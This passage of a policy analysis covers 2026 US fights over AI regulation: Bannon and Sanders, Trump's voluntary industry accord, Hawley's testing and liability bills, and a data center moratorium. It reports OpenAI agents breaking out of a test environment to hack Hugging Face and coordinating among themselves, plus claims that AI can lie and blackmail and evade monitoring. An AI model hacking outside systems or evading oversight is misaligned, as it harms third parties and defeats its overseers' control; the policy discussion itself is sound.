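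Axios reported that the prevailing view at the White House was that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly. Even officials who supported testing had backed away from letting the government approve models.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

Events in September seemed to give Bannon a better opportunity to press his campaign. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). Amodei then published an essay promising to slow Anthropic's most advanced work, citing AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay. AI-related shares fell worldwide on Monday, September 14.

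Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other in Washington the next day, at what the Future of Life Institute called the Pro-Human Assembly. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), the institute also promotes a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which demands that people stay in control, that no small group gain too much power and that companies answer for what they do. The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it assets worth about $665 million in 2021. Both men spent much of their time on stage attacking technology fortunes, so opponents can easily criticize them for appearing at an event organized by a group that such a fortune helped fund, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

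The assembly covered much more than superintelligence. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) described a panel on children's safety at which two parents spoke about children who had killed themselves after harmful conversations with chatbots. The actress Ashley Judd discussed AI's bias against women, and experts from the institute talked about automated weapons and superintelligence. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the investor Frank McCourt also attended. The October statement had sought support for one demand from people with different worries, but speakers at the assembly made many different demands.

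Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence on September 3, when he said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). At the assembly he promised to introduce the bill with Casar the following week. He said the companies' pledges to slow down were a start, but that a driver racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes. He also asked AI executives to stop funding political groups that oppose candidates who favor strict rules, and called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI.

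Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk" but proposed a different response, in which Trump would act by executive order or similar means. He said legislation was "going to be enormously complicated and take a while". He accused the AI companies' chief executives of wanting the public to bear the risks, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits.

The two men also disagreed about China. Curi reported that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, with no access to chips or other American technology, and only then turned to domestic rules. Both a treaty and a quarantine are responses to the objection that an American pause would let China win. A treaty would bind both countries, but Xi would have to agree to it and Washington would need a way to check that he was complying. A quarantine would not require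 Beijing's consent and might slow Chinese companies, but it would not stop them from training models on the chips they have or can make.

A president could in theory use a chip ban as leverage for a treaty. But Bannon described the ban as a break with Beijing, and a government under quarantine has less reason to let American inspectors into its data centers. If the quarantine has to be complete before any domestic limit takes effect, the limit could also be delayed indefinitely, because officials could spend years tightening the quarantine without ever calling it complete.

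Bannon had a point about speed. The House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, and Shepard and Birnbaum thought Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI before the end of the year. Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers might need to impose some guardrails but ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying, "We will lose the race."

Executive action is faster than legislation but easier to undo. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An order requiring government approval of models would be even more vulnerable, because Congress has never given an agency the power to license AI models and companies would probably sue.

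### Trump's answer

President Trump had just refused the help Bannon was asking for. The day before the assembly, Trump called fears for human survival "a hoax" in a series of posts, and rejected new federal guardrails because AI mattered to the economy and to America's lead over China. At the United Nations that month, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The phrase turned Bannon's kind of nationalism against regulation. In Bannon's story, a corrupt elite is building dangerous machines against the people's wishes, whereas in Trump's, an international elite wants to stop Americans from building them. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all just endorsed a slowdown, which helped Trump because listeners who distrusted them could easily conclude that regulation was their plan. Laclau had warned that rivals can take over a movement's language, and in this case the rival was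 Trump, whom most of Bannon's listeners already followed.

On September 29 Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House, and they signed a one-page accord. The signers were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies agreed to keep "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a committee of each board to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

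Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public by breaking their promises.

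The accord could still do some good. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reported to the board might have made such warnings harder to ignore. But the accord doesn't require a company to stop work when an auditor finds a problem, so a company that ignored its own staff could also ignore an auditor.

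The accord falls short of what Bannon asked for in May on nearly every point. He wanted mandatory testing and government approval of models before release, but the accord makes audits voluntary and leaves release decisions to the companies. It is not a frontier limit, because a company can break it and lawfully carry on. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, congratulated the companies on "accepting responsibility".

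It is unclear what Bannon thought of the accord, or whether he has since renewed his demand for government approval. The May letter suggests he would have been disappointed. The executive action he had recommended as the quicker route came two weeks after he called for it, but in it the oligarchs promised to supervise themselves.

Trump also signed an order that day requiring the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and he asked Congress to write the term into law. The change might have little legal effect on a ban, since a bill can define its own terms. The political effect could be larger, because if officials call every chatbot and tax-form assistant "Super Intelligence", people could think that a campaign to prohibit superintelligence is meant to prohibit everyday software.

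After the signing, Trump said that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. On October 4, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the force would be led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials of that rank can reach chief executives directly, but companies will be free to break the agreement unless Trump gives the force power to demand records or halt a project.

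### Loyalty to Trump

Bannon has put his concerns about AI above agreement with Trump's policies. In 2025 he fought the moratorium on state AI laws, which the White House supported. That December he warned that Trump's rush to expand AI would unite the left and right against the president, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that he later backed the proposal by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, to stop building new data centers, although Trump has pushed hard for more of them.

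Bannon has been much more careful about Trump himself. According to Reuters, he criticizes the president's approach to AI but blames the technology companies for it. Sanders told the assembly that Trump's ignorance about AI was "truly embarrassing". Bannon, speaking next, said only that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion" of the president and that they were trying to rise above partisanship. The May letter had praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership", even though he was rejecting its central demand.

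Bannon may believe this, but he would have reason to talk this way even if he didn't, because his plan depends on Trump's signature and he can't easily insult him. Sanders did insult Trump, even though he wants a treaty that only a president could negotiate. But Bannon's approach gives Trump little to fear. Bannon could tell his listeners to abandon Republicans who oppose mandatory testing, but he didn't threaten to do so in any of these statements, or make his support for Trump depend on AI. His listeners had real influence in June 2025, when they could call particular senators before a vote, but there was no such vote when Trump signed a private bargain with six companies.

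## Josh Hawley's bills on children, jobs and dangerous AI

Hawley shares many of Bannon's fears, but as a senator he can introduce bills to address them. He made his case on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of the nationalist right. He predicted that AI would displace truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals while the "tech barons" who built it gained more wealth and influence than anyone before them. UnHerd (2025) reported that he called the result "a new kind of caste system".

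Like Bannon, Hawley blamed transhumanism. In passages collected in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025), he said that America rests on the worth and liberty of the "common man", that transhumanists deny that worth, and that AI threatens that liberty. He repeated a chief executive's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs. He also said that protecting children should be the "lodestar" of any rules on AI. He cited internal Meta documents that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and said that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager to commit suicide.

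In these passages, Hawley worried about the people who would own the machines, and he did not describe an AI system escaping human control. But on September 29, less than four weeks later, he introduced a bill that would have the government study loss of control, and by 2026 he was raising the possibility of human extinction. In his September 2026 letter to Sam Altman, which Axios obtained, he noted that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also called OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its staff knew that their agents had gone rogue.

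When Hawley addresses conservatives, he still talks mostly about power and morals. At a June 2026 gala for American Compass, a conservative think tank that focuses on workers, he warned that AI would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026). This is close to populism as Mudde defined it.

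Some on the right thought Hawley was wrong to target transhumanism. A writer in The American Conservative called it "a fringe notion" that conservatives were using to replace communism as a foe. That may be a fair criticism of the speech, but it has little bearing on his bills, which deal with testing, chatbots, layoffs, electricity and hacking rather than brain implants or genetic enhancement.

### The testing bill

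Hawley wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold the FRONTIER Act later used. The bill covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system, including a company that has only taken steps to begin training one.

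A fixed threshold can become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Until then, a dangerous model trained with slightly less computing than the threshold would stay outside the program.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to set up a program to test advanced systems. Some of the testing would be classified, and the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, is used to secret work. Testers would try to break a model's safeguards at least as skillfully as real attackers. They would then give the company a formal report and recommend ways to contain any risks they found. On request, companies would have to hand over their code, training data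 and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The program would also help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal define this as AI that has all three of the following abilities, or could easily be modified to have them. It can work alone for long periods toward broad goals, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and it may be able to alter itself in ways that get around human control. The second requirement is easier to meet than the Future of Life Institute's definition, because the AI would only have to match people. But the third could exclude a highly capable system that couldn't alter itself.

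The bill would not ban superintelligence, but if it seemed likely to arise, the secretary would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Few Republican bills include the possibility of the government taking over an industry, and this passage would probably alarm AI companies more than the tests.

Section 4 of the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in the program and supplying the information that the secretary requests. Violators would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

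This is a frontier limit because it puts a condition on releasing the most capable models, but the condition is weak. A company that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test, since the bill doesn't require models to pass. It's also unclear whether testing would have to finish before release. An energy secretary could argue that "participate in the program" means waiting for the results, while the company could answer that the program only has to "offer" testing.

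The release condition also does not cover a company's own use of its models, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the company access to a system. It would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The duty to take part in testing could have applied if the models were above the threshold, and government testers might have discovered the danger earlier. But they would have had no power to stop the training or the experiment.

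Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) found that the bill would give the Energy Department no formal power to regulate AI, but argued that its demands for information and its fines would make it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. The bill also provides no new money, so an energy secretary who disliked it could comply by running a very small program, and companies would face little more than paperwork.

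Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, certification and the continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The secretary would update the plan every year until the program ended after seven years. The largest effects might come later, because a licensing law based on the plan could be much stricter than anything in Hawley's bill.

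Gathering evidence before writing permanent rules is a reasonable answer to the "evidence dilemma", but it takes time. Congress would not have to vote on the plan and could easily spend another year or two debating it. By then, if Hobbhahn is right, companies could already have fully automated AI researchers.

### Loss of control and lost jobs in one definition

The tests would measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Hawley and Blumenthal's list of such incidents includes loss of control, scheming against human operators, use as a weapon by an adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and an attempt at any of the listed incidents counts as one.

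The bill's testing program covers both jobs and loss of control. Companies could deploy a model whatever the tests showed about either, so including labor markets widens the program's subject without changing the condition on release.

However, it could weaken the testing. A tester can put a model in a simulated office and see whether it disables its monitoring. No comparable experiment could show that a model will erode the labor market, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it, what it costs and whether new jobs appear. Economists could forecast the effect, but that would require different data and skills. With no new money, a secretary who cared mainly about jobs could devote much of the program's effort to them, leaving less for testing dangerous behavior.

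The permanent plan would be a much broader limit if Congress later required a license to release a model and let officials refuse the license because of the model's effect on employment. It would also be easier to attack, because opponents could call it a federal veto over any software that saves labor. A legislator who accepted the argument about loss of control might still vote against it for that reason. But unions and worried parents would have more reason to support the bill, and a testing program with no supporters outside AI safety would probably not pass.

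The bill defines loss of control very broadly. An AI system meets the definition if it deviates from its operators' rules or acts beyond the scope they intended, even if they can switch it off at once. The Hugging Face attack would clearly count, but so might a customer service bot that offered an unauthorized refund. A broad definition helps officials notice early warnings. But unless they ranked incidents by severity, Congress could overlook a few alarming cases in a report that also listed thousands of ordinary errors.

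### Chatbots, layoffs, electricity and liability

Hawley has put his other demands into separate bills. The GUARD Act, which he introduced on October 28, 2025, would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. Blumenthal, Republican Katie Britt of Alabama, and Democrats Mark Warner of Virginia and Chris Murphy of Connecticut cosponsored it that day (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves attended the bill's introduction.

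The GUARD Act would require chatbots to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a company would commit a crime if it knowingly or recklessly gave minors access to chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct. Encouraging a minor to commit self-harm or violence would also bring criminal penalties. Companies would have to verify users' ages, which they could hardly do without checking adults too. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups considered the bill's language too broad.

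In November 2025 Hawley and Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. The bill would not stop any layoffs, but it would give Congress better data than chief executives' forecasts. In February 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which is meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. It would affect what AI companies pay for power, and only indirectly how fast they could build.

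Two more bills concern liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies under product liability law. Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, leads the bill, which he and Hawley introduced in late September 2025. Hawley announced the newest bill, which deals with AI agents that hack other people's computers, on September 29, 2026. He and Murphy had introduced it by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

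| Bill | Introduced | Cosponsors | Committee action | Latest status | Frontier limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 29, 2025 | Blumenthal | In Commerce; no vote by June 2026 | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote in September 2026 | Yes, but weak |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Late September 2025 | Durbin leads; Hawley cosponsors | No vote by June 2026 | Introduced | No |
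| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | October 28, 2025 | 19 senators: 13 Democrats, 6 Republicans | Passed Judiciary 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026 | On the Senate calendar since May 11, 2026 | No |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Warner | Went to committee | No reported vote | No |
| GRID Act | February 2026 | Blumenthal | Went to committee | No reported vote | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | By October 1, 2026 | Murphy | No reported vote | Introduced | No |

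The child-safety bill, the GUARD Act, has moved the furthest. Its cosponsors, listed in U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), range from Mike Lee, a Utah conservative, to Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island liberal. Hawley said in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* that the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* shows that the bill reached the Senate calendar 11 days later, which made it eligible for a floor vote but did not guarantee one.

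Other bills on children and chatbots have also advanced. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes a milder rule requiring chatbots to tell minors that they are AI. Several senators called the package "toothless". In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

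The testing bill, by comparison, has not advanced. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Hawley sits on the Judiciary Committee, which handled the GUARD Act, but Ted Cruz, who led the Senate effort to block state AI laws, chairs Commerce and largely controls what it considers. The lack of progress therefore doesn't show that Hawley cares less about the testing bill.

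Hawley also used the summer's hacking incidents to press for the testing bill. In a September letter, he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes colleagues in both parties who doubted that anything would pass. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished work and then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

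Keeping Hawley's proposals in separate bills helps the case for frontier limits, because the testing program would not have to wait for a layoff report or a chatbot ban, as it might in one large bill with conditions between its parts. But it also lets the Senate pass the GUARD Act and ignore the rest. Nobody has publicly offered Hawley a vote on child safety in return for dropping the testing bill, so it is hard to say which he would choose. All six bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3.

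### The September hearing

On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". His subcommittee oversees disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so it could publicize the danger but could not vote on a bill pending in the Commerce Committee. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

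Painter's account of the Hugging Face attack took up much of the hearing. He said roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. "These are our warning shots," Hobbhahn said. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, including while a company used it internally.

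Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more worried about what companies would do with AI inside their own labs. Liu quoted him describing a future with "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". Kokotajlo put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 50 percent, and suggested that the government push computing power away from that work. His proposal would limit frontier development directly, which none of Hawley's bills would do.

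Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial computer systems, talked about human attackers. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed an intruder toward the network that ran the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was mostly making familiar attacks faster and easier, and warned that many small American utilities lacked the staff to watch their networks. Better security would help against such an attack whether a person or a runaway agent started it.

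Hawley emphasized developers' responsibility for AI agents. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, and he argued that if a recklessly made agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, its makers should be responsible. He summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it".

Hawley had made this argument before, when he and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked why AI should be different. The bill defines any AI system as a "covered product", so the law would apply to a frontier agent as well as a child's chatbot. Hawley can therefore apply a liability rule he first considered because of a grieving parent to an agent that breaks into a power station.

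Existing criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires proof that a person intended the intrusion. OpenAI's staff meant to test their agents, but nobody has shown that they meant to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry.

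Hawley and Murphy's bill would amend the statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), published in Taiwan, calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes separate rules for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who make it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face civil and criminal penalties, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

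In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. It was measuring its agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. The dispute would be over whether its supposedly isolated test environment was a reasonable precaution. That standard is more lenient than "if you break it, you pay for it", because a company that took reasonable precautions could avoid paying for damage it caused.

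Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to go further. He said that negligence law, product liability and rules against unfair or deceptive business practices might already apply to AI companies, but predicted "a lot of confusing case law". Where an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, he wanted Congress to consider strict liability, under which the victim must prove that the product caused the harm but not that the company was careless. Nobody yet knows how to make a reliably safe frontier AI agent, so a court that asked whether a company had been reasonably careful might compare it with competitors whose precautions could be just as poor.

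### What liability can do about a catastrophe

The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act relies on the argument that the threat of a lawsuit can change what a company does before anyone is harmed. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money preventing them, and its engineers may know better than any regulator where to spend it. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose internal documents, and insurers may demand better safeguards before they agree to cover a risky product.

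Liability should work best for moderate-sized accidents, such as the break-ins of 2026. If preventing them required better monitoring and stronger containment, those measures might also prevent some larger disasters. A company that had to pay for every intrusion might have noticed its agents' misconduct sooner than OpenAI did.

The incentive fails when the damage is greater than the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model that might cause a $10 trillion disaster, and a safeguard would lower the chance of that disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, to society. But the developer can't lose more than its $500 billion, so the safeguard lowers its expected liability by at most 1 percent of that, or $5 billion. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, a company thinking only about liability won't buy it, even though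 the benefit to society is five times the cost.

Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a case easier to win but doesn't give the company any more money to pay damages. Prison would deter some executives who could walk away from a bankrupt company. But if an AI killed everyone, or took control of the institutions that enforce the law, there would be no trial. Executives would presumably want to avoid that outcome for their own sake, and fear of a lawsuit wouldn't give them any more reason to. As Bannon put it, "you can't unwind this", so only a rule that applies before the disaster can deal with the worst case.

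Courts can sometimes act before an injury. On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. It is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The court order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Such an order could justify penalties for another break-in, but a judge enforcing a computer-access law is unlikely to decide which models a company may train.

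Hawley's testing bill would give officials a chance to find dangers before a model is released, but no power to keep a dangerous model off the market. His liability bills could complement it by adding real penalties. Those penalties may come too late to prevent a catastrophe, however, so the liability bills could not replace a stronger testing bill.

### The Republican reply about China

Hawley had already opposed his party's leaders in 2025 over blocking state AI laws, and most Republicans at the hearing did not follow him. Scott said several times that "the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst accepted people's fears about the technology but said the country must keep innovating and not "fall behind China". Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, was more open to new rules. She raised fraud and harm to children,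 and asked about transparency and incident reporting.

The argument about China also appeals to some Democrats. Gary Peters of Michigan said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits.

If the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting military advantage, an American pause could be dangerous even if the technology is dangerous too. But no country can gain that advantage from a system it cannot control. The strength of the argument against a pause therefore depends partly on whether loss of control or a Chinese victory is more likely, and neither side has much direct evidence.

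None of Hawley's bills would pause AI development, so the argument about China is weaker against them. A company could satisfy the testing bill by cooperating, and would lose much time only if officials interpreted "participate" strictly. The AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, so Chinese companies selling in the United States could not escape liability entirely, though collecting damages from them would be harder. A better objection based on China is that if the Energy Department held copies of the most capable models, Chinese spies would have another place to steal them from.

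Republican leaders have not settled on one alternative. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has said AI will eventually need at least "light touch" regulation, while Speaker Johnson prefers a voluntary framework like Trump's, according to Politico reporting relayed in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Politico also wrote that Democrats' praise for Hawley at the hearing could give him an important part in writing AI legislation in 2027, whichever party won the elections.

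In 2025 Hawley also introduced a bill that would bar American developers from advancing AI inside China and ban trade in AI technology between the two countries. It resembles Bannon's quarantine, but Bannon wanted that in place before domestic rules. Hawley introduced his China bill separately from his testing bill, so Congress could pass either one first.

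## The data center moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez put most of their demands into one bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, whereas Hawley spread his over several. The act would stop companies from building or expanding data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, wealth, electricity bills and the environment. Sanders wants the moratorium partly because he fears that people could lose control of AI, though he talked mainly about jobs when he first campaigned on the subject.

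### From jobs to extinction

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders, the committee's senior minority member, had told his staff to study how AI might affect workers. The staff got the 97 million figure by asking one of OpenAI's models.

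The staff started with a federal database that breaks occupations down into tasks. They asked GPT-4.1 whether machines could do each of 15,638 tasks, from 774 occupations, within ten years. It could answer fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. The staff combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people who held that job in 2023. For heavy truck drivers, the percentage was 47, or about a million of roughly 2.2 million.

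The weakest step in the staff's model is inferring lost jobs from automated tasks. If software takes over half of an accountant's tasks, the firm might dismiss half of its accountants, but it might also keep them all and take on more clients, or decide that the software costs more than it saves. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, objected that the model barely accounts for these last two possibilities. He had earlier found that a small change in method could move an estimate of jobs lost to AI from 47 percent to 9 percent. A critic on the left, writing for the LPE Project, complained that Sanders was relying on ChatGPT and repeating the industry's hype.

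Rinehart also pointed out that Americans leave or lose 480 to 720 million jobs in a normal decade, so 100 million is a modest share. This argument is less persuasive. Someone who loses a job in a normal year can usually look for a similar one, but the staff were worried that some kinds of work might disappear altogether. The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen". Sanders was less careful when he cited the number in the Senate four months later, calling the report "well-researched" and not mentioning ChatGPT.

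The staff recommended nine remedies, including a 32-hour week, a tax on robots and a ban on stock buybacks. None of them would limit what an AI company could build. The staff also wrote that software engineers were creating their own replacements, which could then create further replacements. This came close to describing recursive self-improvement, but they presented it as a threat to the engineers' jobs.

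In an interview in the summer of 2025, Sanders said that a leading AI expert had just told him that people might not be able to control the technology. He called this "the doomsday scenario" and listed it second, after jobs. When he endorsed a national moratorium on data centers that December, probably the first member of Congress to do so, he stressed other reasons. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, reported that he cited employment and children's development.

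The idea for the moratorium came from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that called for one in October 2025, rather than from Sanders or anyone in AI safety. The group's policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the proposal "out of hand". In December more than 200 advocacy groups asked Congress for a moratorium, citing electricity bills and the climate, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders took up this existing demand and gradually added his own reasons.

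On February 20, 2026, Sanders and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, spoke at a Stanford University town hall about whether "the oligarchs or the people" would control AI, San José Spotlight reported. During the trip, Sanders also met AI researchers, who told him that the companies were building the plane while flying it. Geoffrey Hinton and other experts had told him there was a real chance of losing control. By April he had appeared in a widely watched video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety advocate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

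### The speech of February 25

Five days after the town hall, Sanders gave a Senate speech that the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. He began by saying that AI would affect jobs, democracy, emotional well-being, education and war. He then said that, "further, and frighteningly", superintelligent AI might escape human control and threaten the human race.

In the body of the speech, he first asked who was pushing AI and who would benefit, and named Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel. He spent longest on unemployment, then discussed the meaning that people find in work and teenagers who make friends with chatbots. He returned to extinction only after these topics, and finished with the electricity and water that data centers use.

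Sanders spoke only briefly about the risk of extinction. He said that the people who build AI do not fully understand how it makes decisions, and that it can already lie, cheat and blackmail. He asked what it would be able to do in ten years, when it would be far smarter. He did not describe AI improving itself, a possibility that leads many researchers to think humans could suddenly lose control of it.

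Sanders connected these worries in two ways. He blamed them all on a handful of billionaires who wanted more wealth and power, and he said those billionaires were moving faster than Congress could respond. Blaming a common culprit fuses the problems but doesn't show that they have a common solution. His point about speed is a better argument for a moratorium, because legislators could use the extra time to work on any of the problems he listed.

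Job loss and extinction also have a closer connection, which Sanders touched on but did not explain when he quoted OpenAI's stated mission of building "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that capable could replace most workers, and for the same reason it would be hard to stop if it turned against its operators. Electricity bills have no such connection with extinction, because a data center can raise its neighbors' bills even if it is only used to generate advertisements.

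Sanders said he would introduce a bill "for all of these reasons". On April 29, a month after introducing it, he hosted a discussion of existential risk at the Capitol, which researchers in China joined online. He no longer always opened with the subject of jobs, and Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) quoted him comparing AI to "a runaway train with no brakes".

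### What the bill would halt

The U.S. Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the wiring to send at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Under this second test, the bill would cover a large facility before anyone had used it for AI.

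The moratorium would halt new data center construction, construction already under way, and upgrades. Since the definition of a data center includes its server racks, replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade.

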